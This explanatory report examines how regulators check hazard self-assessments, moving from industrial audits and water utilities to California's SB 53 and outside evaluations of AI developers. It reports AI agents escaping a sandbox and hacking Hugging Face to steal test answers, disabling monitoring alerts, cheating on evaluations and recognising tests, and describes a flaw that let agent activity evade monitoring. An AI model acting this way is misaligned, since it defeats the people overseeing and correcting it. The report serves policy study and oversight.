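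All the plants had the same duty to have an audit, and the audits covered the same things, so the difference between the groups is due to the checking. But random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. A regulator that adopted only the cheapest of the three might get a smaller effect.

Gujarat's auditors were measuring smoke, which a second engineer can measure again a few weeks later (the second of the four tests). The results should apply well to similar facts, such as how much ammonia a plant holds or whether a valve closes in time, but less well to judgements. If an auditor accepts a weak argument about fire, a rechecker can only offer another opinion. Paying for accuracy also won't reveal a hazard that neither the auditor nor the rechecker has thought of, though an auditor who doesn't fear losing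 the client may be more willing to mention the hazards they do notice.

### Who has the staff and the power?

American nuclear regulation already works a bit like the Gujarat reform. In fiscal 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent about $800 million on licensing and regulating commercial reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013), or about $8 million for each of the 100 operating reactors. Most of that money came from fees on the industry, but the plants can't choose their inspectors. The Commission kept its own inspectors permanently at the plants.

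Even well-funded checkers disagree. Between 2000 and 2012, the Commission's regional office with the fewest reactors and inspection hours recorded the most low-risk findings, though the offices differed less on serious ones. Plants in that region may have had more small problems, but officials and industry representatives suspected that inspectors in different regions were applying different standards. The Commission hadn't thoroughly investigated. The number of faults recorded for an operator can therefore depend on who inspects it, so repeat measurements like Gujarat's would be useful for checking inspectors as well as auditors.

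The water sector has neither the money nor the clear authority. In March 2023 EPA told states to examine utilities' cybersecurity during the on-site inspections they already carried out every three years. Opponents sued, arguing that EPA had skipped required procedures and exceeded its powers, and EPA withdrew the instruction that October. Dave Hinchman, a director at GAO, told Federal News Network in *Our drinking water systems are more connected than ever* (2026) that EPA says it has no authority to tell utilities what to do, but he wasn't sure GAO completely agreed. GAO had recommended that EPA review its powers and ask Congress for more if it needed them.

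Meanwhile, EPA itself identified weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025 and worked with the utilities to fix them, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025*. This approach doesn't rely on the utilities' own assessments, which may be false or shallow, but it covers only the kinds of weakness that EPA knows how to look for.

One of several bills before Congress would revise the assessments and expand oversight of them. Another would have an independent organisation write cybersecurity standards and enforce them under EPA's supervision, as already happens for the electricity grid. Several water associations support this. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting the assessments for checking would bring back the risk that attackers steal them. Inspectors could avoid this by reading the documents at the utility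 and taking away only their own conclusions. EPA's inspectors already read assessments on site, but at the current rate they won't reach most utilities for decades.

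## What must AI developers now assess and report?

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first American law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Like the law Congress wrote for water utilities, it lists the subjects to assess, but it leaves the depth and method of the assessment to the developer. New York and Illinois have passed laws that closely follow it, and both take effect in January 2027. The European Union's rules for these models go further, and officials have been able to enforce them since August 2026.

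### A plan the developer writes for itself

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

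A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework, the kind of document that companies promised in Seoul. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside evaluators and managing the risks of models it uses internally.

The law is about *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

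SB 53 sets no minimum depth for the assessments and no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. But a large developer must follow its own framework, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. The law therefore compels assessment only indirectly, by holding the developer to whatever assessments it chose to promise.

Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for breaking a firm promise, but hardly at all for failing to do something it only said it might consider. This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

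The first public dispute under the law concerned wording of this kind. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law in how it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had complied, and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its framework. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, a company that writes its own rules can benefit from leaving them unclear.

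The law is firmer about what a company must publish when it releases a model. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large one must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this is enough. A large developer that released a model with no such document, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now be breaking the law.

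Comparing system cards from before and after January 2026 would be a decent test of what a duty to publish adds, because companies can keep using the same kind of document. The comparison would work best for companies whose testing hadn't changed much between the two cards.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law doesn't require them to send it to the state.

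### What the state receives

A model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Because the duty applies to "any" assessment, a company that has made none has nothing to summarise. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that a reporting duty triggered by a risk assessment, with no minimum requirements for the assessment, encourages companies to skip it or do it less rigorously. Matthews and Postlewaite predicted the same of sellers. SB 53 makes it harder to skip the assessment, because a company's framework must cover the risks of internal use and the company must follow it. The law does much less to stop a company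 from promising a shallow assessment and then carrying it out.

Very few people will see the summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, but the law doesn't require it to cover the summaries. Another clause lets officials pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't mention the summaries.

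There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, as there were for keeping the water utilities' assessments secret. But it is usually the federal government that deals with threats to national security, and Arnold and Llerena think the internal assessments are among the most likely sources of information about such threats. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't tell how many summaries have arrived, how long they are or whether anyone in Sacramento has acted on one.

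Companies must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law describes a short form covering the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. A company could complete the form without explaining how the safeguards failed, how it discovered the incident or whether there had been earlier warnings.

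The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. If the state detected one skimped assessment in fifty (an invented rate), the expected penalty would be at most $20,000, which is probably less than a careful assessment costs.

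SB 53 also protects voluntary reporting, and this part of the law depends least on how a company words its framework. A developer may not retaliate against staff who work on serious safety risks for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, if they have reasonable cause. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

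### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off their safety filters and confined them to an isolated computing environment. Agents running on the models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

This attack seems to be both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in California's definition of catastrophic risk. But according to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

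The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm to have already occurred. Stealing or altering a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the same is true of losing control of a model. The third kind is a catastrophe, defined as 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. None of the three covers an attack that hurt nobody and did limited financial damage.

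The fourth kind needs no harm, but it has several conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena go through the conditions and find each of them uncertain:

- **Deception.** The agents got round their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which may be deception. But they may also have used every means they had without trying to hide it.
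- **The evaluation.** OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think that the exception arguably doesn't cover an attack on a real company, while KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the whole test as excluded.
- **Increased risk.** This is the hardest to satisfy. Any improvement in a model's hacking makes a disaster somewhat more likely, and a break-in with limited damage is a long way from 50 deaths.

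Arnold and Llerena interpret the evaluation exception more accurately, because the law limits it to tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. But that reading alone wouldn't have been enough to require a report. They object more broadly that a company has to know how serious an incident was before the duty applies, even though reports are meant to help the authorities find that out. They would require reports based on what people could learn from an incident, for example about unexpected capabilities or a security failure. Theft of weights and loss of control would count even without any injury.

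A different case from the autumn looks closer to the fourth kind. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this deceptively and outside a test, most of the conditions would be met, and the remaining question would be whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. OpenAI may have filed a report with the state, but the public would not know because such reports are confidential.

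Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI's, and those didn't trigger California's law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of all these breakouts from the companies involved. KQED points out that silence from other developers doesn't show that their models have never escaped.

Even under a broader definition, reporting would depend on how well developers monitor their agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so one that monitors its agents badly will find fewer incidents to report and will report them later.

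### More than eighty losses of control

California learned more through the Attorney General's general investigative powers. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, as it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Alabama's attorney general had also subpoenaed OpenAI by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

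California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state claims this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

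If the figure is right, it is the best evidence so far that voluntary reporting by an AI developer leaves out a lot. OpenAI had been unusually open for the industry, publishing its own technical reports and those of independent investigators, but the official count was still higher than the public one. OpenAI must already have known about the incidents it counted, so the difference is evidence about its willingness to disclose them. It doesn't show whether a legal order would make a developer find incidents it had missed.

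The figure has weaknesses too. It comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the opening pages of the complaint don't define a loss of control, so the 80 could include anything from serious attacks to brief, harmless escapes. OpenAI may also have told the state about minor cases that it didn't think worth publishing. Its spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

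A subpoena is also a poor substitute for a hazard study. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some of the incidents only in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Such a dispute is less likely when the law specifies in advance what a report must contain.

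The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither claim depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from the disputed practices. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. The case had only just begun in late November.

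### Other states, Europe and China

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, so an event that falls outside one definition falls outside all three. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours therefore does not apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. New York's act also creates an office to oversee developers.

Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, the first any state has required of AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Someone other than the developer will examine what the developer does, but how much this helps depends on what the auditors check. If they check only whether a company follows its own framework, a company whose framework requires very little could still pass.

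The European Union comes closest to compelling a study. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of models with *systemic risk* to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

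A code of practice from 2025 offers developers one way to show that they comply. Those that sign it agree to give the AI Office a report on each model, covering how they assessed the risks and why they consider them acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it has met its duties under Article 55. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

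American officials might eventually learn about American models from the European Commission. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, and they recommend that the United States use this provision.

Since 2023, China has required a security assessment from companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. The companies must also register their algorithms with the authorities. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, so it overlaps only partly with the catastrophic risks that the American laws cover.

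President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing the most powerful AI models to report their plans and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord on developing AI responsibly, which NPR describes as nonbinding.

| | Does it compel a study? | What the government sees |
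|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Published reports, plus confidential summaries and incident reports |
| **New York, RAISE Act (2027)** | Much the same | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| **Illinois, SB 315 (2027)** | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit | Much the same |
| **EU AI Act** | Yes | Incident reports, model reports from those who sign the code, and what the Commission demands |
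| **China's 2023 rules** | Yes, largely on content | The assessment and the registration |
| **US order of 2023 (revoked)** | Mainly a duty to report test results | Test results and training plans |
| **White House accord** | No | Whatever companies agree to provide |

No two of these regimes differ only in whether assessment is compulsory. If European officials learn more than Californian ones, the reason could be the duty to assess, the detail of the code or the larger fines.

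### The case for trusting first

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is a sympathetic guide to laws like SB 53. It starts from a dilemma: because AI changes so fast, legislating early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies then check their claims.

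A good argument for management-based regulation in a young field is that a detailed test written into California law in 2025 might already be obsolete. But SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, yet the law gives it no inspectors and no right to read the assessments behind the summaries. The Attorney General can sue over a materially false statement, but not if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

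*Trust but Verify* accepts that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. Its contributors have varied experience in the field, and some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services.

Others doubt that disclosure can work at all. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles for governing AI, finds only partial or vague agreement with them and calls it "foundational but limited". The score depends on the choice of principles, but the scarcity of public information from the law's first year also suggests that the law is limited.

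Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, tougher bill, so Wiener had to write one that Newsom would sign. Newsom signed SB 53 after changes to overcome industry resistance.

### What California may do next

Governor Newsom now wants to require much more of AI developers than the law he signed in 2025 does. On 18 November 2026 his office released recommendations from California's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

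Outside testing would change the regime more than any adjustment to deadlines or fines, because a developer could no longer decide how deeply to look. The testers would be private organisations licensed by the state. They would need enough access to the models and would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state might also assign testers to developers, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories.

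CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the other proposals. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents, and critical ones within 48 hours. They would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design AI. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

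The most contentious proposal would let officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order when the danger had passed.

None of this is law yet. Newsom said on 23 November that his staff had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

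A shutdown power would be useful only if somebody noticed the danger in time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of its agents' part in it days later. A 48-hour reporting deadline that started then would have produced a report only after the attack was over. The proposed testing during development might have done more good if it had covered the environment meant to contain the agents.

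### Burden, rigidity and a patchwork of laws

The main objection to state laws is that a company operating nationwide may face fifty different ones. So far the states have mostly avoided this. New York amended its act to bring it closer to California's, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds some remaining differences. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three laws form one regime, with shared definitions and additions from each state. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and calls the states' convergence on a common standard "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

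California's new proposals would weaken that agreement unless other states copied them. Newsom has asked the federal government to adopt them or treat them as a minimum, but it has actively opposed state regulation of these models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict, so a company would not have to report twice once such a standard exists.

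The present laws mainly burden companies that can afford to comply. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from a group that speaks for startups, objects that a template suited to the largest developers still affects the small firms that build on their models. SB 53 doesn't require a small firm to write a framework, so the effect would be indirect, through higher prices or tighter terms of use. The objection could become stronger under the November proposals if they cover startups, which is unclear. The governor's summary refers to standards that "all AI companies" must follow, while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models.

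Critics also worry that detailed rules will become outdated, but this can happen to light laws too, and it has already happened to SB 53. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law requires no such review for the definition of "critical safety incident", which the Hugging Face attack showed to be outdated, and the Office of Emergency Services has no stated power to widen it. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited authority to revise what companies must report as the technology changes. Developers would be less certain about their future duties, but the state could respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for the legislature.

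## How far can an AI developer's self-assessment be checked?

California now makes large AI developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, but the law gives the state no inspectors to repeat the work. Outsiders can still check some of it if a developer publishes enough or gives them access. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, is a good test of how much outsiders can check, because independent evaluators had tried the model before its release and had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for almost a year.

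### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic made four main judgements about severe risks in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. They concern weapons, cyberattacks, the use of AI to speed up AI research, and *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer never intended.

| Risk | Anthropic's judgement | Main evidence in the card | Did METR test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Could help with known weapons but not novel ones | Differs only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and shares several of its weaknesses | No |
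| Cyberattacks | No sign that it can develop new kinds of attack | Anthropic's own tests, in which it equalled or beat two earlier models | No |
| Speeding up AI research | Far from replacing researchers; no sustained doubling of the pace of development | Internal measures and outside testing | Yes |
| Misalignment | Low risk of catastrophe | A risk report from August 2026 | No |

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic named METR and Frontier Design as outside testers in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). METR had remote access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a restricted version of a public competition in AI research (METR, 2026). It wanted to know whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the development of Opus 5.5, and whether the new model would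 do so now. It did not assess the model's alignment or try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds.

### Four checks on one card

Anyone can confirm that Anthropic did an assessment, because the card and the August report are public, but it is harder to confirm that the data are true. METR tested research ability with its own tasks, so some of the evidence on that doesn't depend on Anthropic's figures. For misalignment, Anthropic relied heavily on an automated audit of about 2,000 simulated scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*), and METR didn't repeat that audit.

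One reason to believe the results is that some of them are unflattering. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A company inventing its data would be very unlikely to invent that result. But a developer can be frank about a refusal rate and still be wrong, or less frank, about something that would delay a release.

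Outside testers also depend on developers. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, many of its checks relied on OpenAI's assurances. For example, OpenAI confirmed that METR had not missed a technique that would bring out more of the model's abilities, and METR had to take OpenAI's word for this.

Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It is hard to tell whether this conclusion follows from the data, because the company has to estimate how fast its researchers would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe.

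Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

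The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that by November METR had its own estimate, which was that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a newer internal model, so it doesn't show that the September judgement was wrong, but it leaves a real chance that the pace has already doubled. thezvi complains that Anthropic was too confident when it again ruled this out in November, which seems fair if he has reported the estimate correctly.

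A developer's self-assessment can also miss something important. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, relied on an earlier judgement that a similar model posed "very low" alignment risk. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It had not detected these incidents when they happened. By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

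Anthropic was right to raise the rating from "very low" to "low", but it did so after looking back at events that the earlier assessments had missed. Readers also can't tell from these labels how much its view changed. If "very low" meant one in 10,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000, the estimate rose tenfold. But if the company had no particular numbers in mind, nobody can check later whether either rating was accurate.

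### What a reactor has that a model lacks

Engineers can estimate a reactor's accident risk from the recorded failures of its pumps and generators. An AI model has no comparable parts with failure records, and there is no history of AI catastrophes to calibrate a probability against.

Tests give a rough measure of how often a model fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a model passes 2,000 independent scenarios without a failure. Statisticians would then be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by 2,000, or 0.15 per cent. A model with a failure rate just under that limit could still fail about 1,500 times a day if it handled a million tasks a day. A test of 2,000 scenarios also can't rule out a rare but disastrous failure.

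Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so a hidden fault in one copy is in all of them, and setting one copy to watch another may not help much. The flood at the pumping station was a smaller case of the same problem.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the example, if the model recognised nine in ten scenarios as tests and behaved unusually well in those, only 200 scenarios would show its normal behaviour. The upper limit on its failure rate would rise to 1.5 per cent, and the testers wouldn't know which 200 scenarios to count. A chemical plant can also tidy up before an inspection, but its storage tanks behave the same whether or not an inspector is there. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

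Another difficulty is that models change quickly. Oroville's spillway stood for about half a century, so reviewers who missed its weakness had many chances to look again. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and Mythos 5.2 by November. METR's review of the February report came out in May and covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*), so it did not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

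Self-assessment results can change noticeably in two months. Anthropic had expert teams work on biology problems with its models, and graders estimated how long the same work would have taken without the models. The estimate was 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 in September and 15 for Mythos 5.2 two months later. The results may have differed for reasons other than the models, and Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.2 to be below its threshold for novel weapons. But an inspector relying on the September figure would have been well out of date by the end of the year.

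Some tests have also become too easy. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that METR could barely measure Mythos Preview and could give only a lower limit of 16 hours. If a later model also exceeds that limit, the test can't show whether it has a longer time horizon than Mythos Preview.

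Once a model passes every test for a dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on judgement. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the Opus 5 card, thezvi complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". That is unkind to the people making the judgements, who may well be right, but outsiders can't check their conclusions by rerunning a test.

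Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. A model that gets the answer by cheating has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown another ability that might be worrying.

### Can anyone make a safety case for AI?

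Anthropic's August report is the closest equivalent, for its models, to an offshore safety case. The section on misalignment rests on eight claims. Roughly, Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much serious harm unnoticed, and that the bad behaviour it knows about would cause little expected harm. It considers a severe and pervasive hidden fault very unlikely. If a model did have a hidden fault, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would have a fair chance of preventing a catastrophe. It also claims to have considered the right threats, which is the hardest claim for an outsider to check.

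*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four ways to argue that an advanced AI model is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it from causing one, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first argument is the easiest to check, but it gets weaker with each generation of models. That pushes developers towards arguments about control and trustworthiness, which depend much more on internal evidence.

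Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, argued in 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if AI advanced quickly. Leveson's complaint about biased safety cases also applies to AI developers.

Anthropic bases its claim that a severe and pervasive hidden fault is very unlikely on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and its alignment tests. The strength of this combined evidence depends on how independent the four sources are. For example, if each gives false reassurance one time in five, four independent sources would all do so together once in 625 times, but sources that share a blind spot could do so as often as once in five. Anthropic describes its confidence in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", so a reader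 can't tell how much independence it assumes.

The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude is Anthropic's own model, so although it may spot some real errors, its review can't replace an independent one, especially on whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

Safety cases still seem worth writing for AI. METR could reject Anthropic's reasoning about research acceleration because Anthropic had set it out. Test scores alone would have given METR much less to disagree with. But an accepted AI safety case does not offer the same assurance as one for an oil platform, where engineers have decades of data on leaks, fires and valve failures.

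### Checking from the outside

The least intrusive check is to read the developer's report and question it. METR did this with Anthropic's pilot risk report in October 2025. Most of the evidence was public, including test results, trials with deliberately flawed models and observations of models in use. METR acknowledged that its practices would not have stood up to a developer trying to game the review.

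METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of the next report it reviewed, on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work. It reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to change the public one to match the second. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk was low, but worried that models had weakened the evidence about alignment by recognising tests, and thought that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected.

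METR agreed with one of Anthropic's risk conclusions and found another inadequately supported. That is a better sign than agreement with both would have been, since reviewers who approve everything provide little information. But METR mostly examined evidence that Anthropic had selected, so it was poorly placed to notice omissions.

Governments can run their own tests on a developer's models. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a network attack from start to finish, The Decoder reported in May 2026. The institute expected this to affect only weak, unprotected networks at first. Such tests mainly require access to the model and people who understand the field, so they work well for establishing what a model can do. They are of little use for judging whether the developer would notice if its own agents misbehaved. The institute also relies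 on companies to cooperate before a release, because British law doesn't oblige them to hand over their models.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looked at companies as well as models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review private information. METR asked whether the companies' AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR says the companies could decide which private evidence it published but had no editorial control.

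Other agreements have given developers more control over the published text. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for the Opus 5.5 card, though METR signed off on the final text. Both arrangements make unfavourable passages less likely to be published, though neither proves that a company removed any.

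### How much assurance?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a favourable audit should reassure readers. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company provides and mostly judge the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

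In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the highest level reached in practice. They recommended it as the starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. If they were right, no audit of an AI developer at the time could have ruled out that the company was deceiving the auditor.

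They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and each finding to expire when any of its assumptions stops being true. This suits AI well. An audit of a dam might reasonably stand for five years, but a finding about how a company monitors its agents could be wrong a week later if the company gives the agents a new tool.

### Evaluators with a desk inside

An *embedded* evaluator works inside the company, with access much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely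 to be monitored. METR thought this flaw was far from obvious to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

This is the best evidence so far that outsiders can find hazards that an AI developer has missed. Anthropic volunteered for the exercise, so a legal duty can't explain the result. The depth of access made the difference, because nobody testing the finished model from outside could have found a fault in the company's monitoring software.

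The other trial began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They questioned how the company had compiled the data it gave them and asked for a fuller set of transcripts. But they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had too much material to analyze themselves, so they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

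In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators continuously. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Anthropic has since gone further in practice, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

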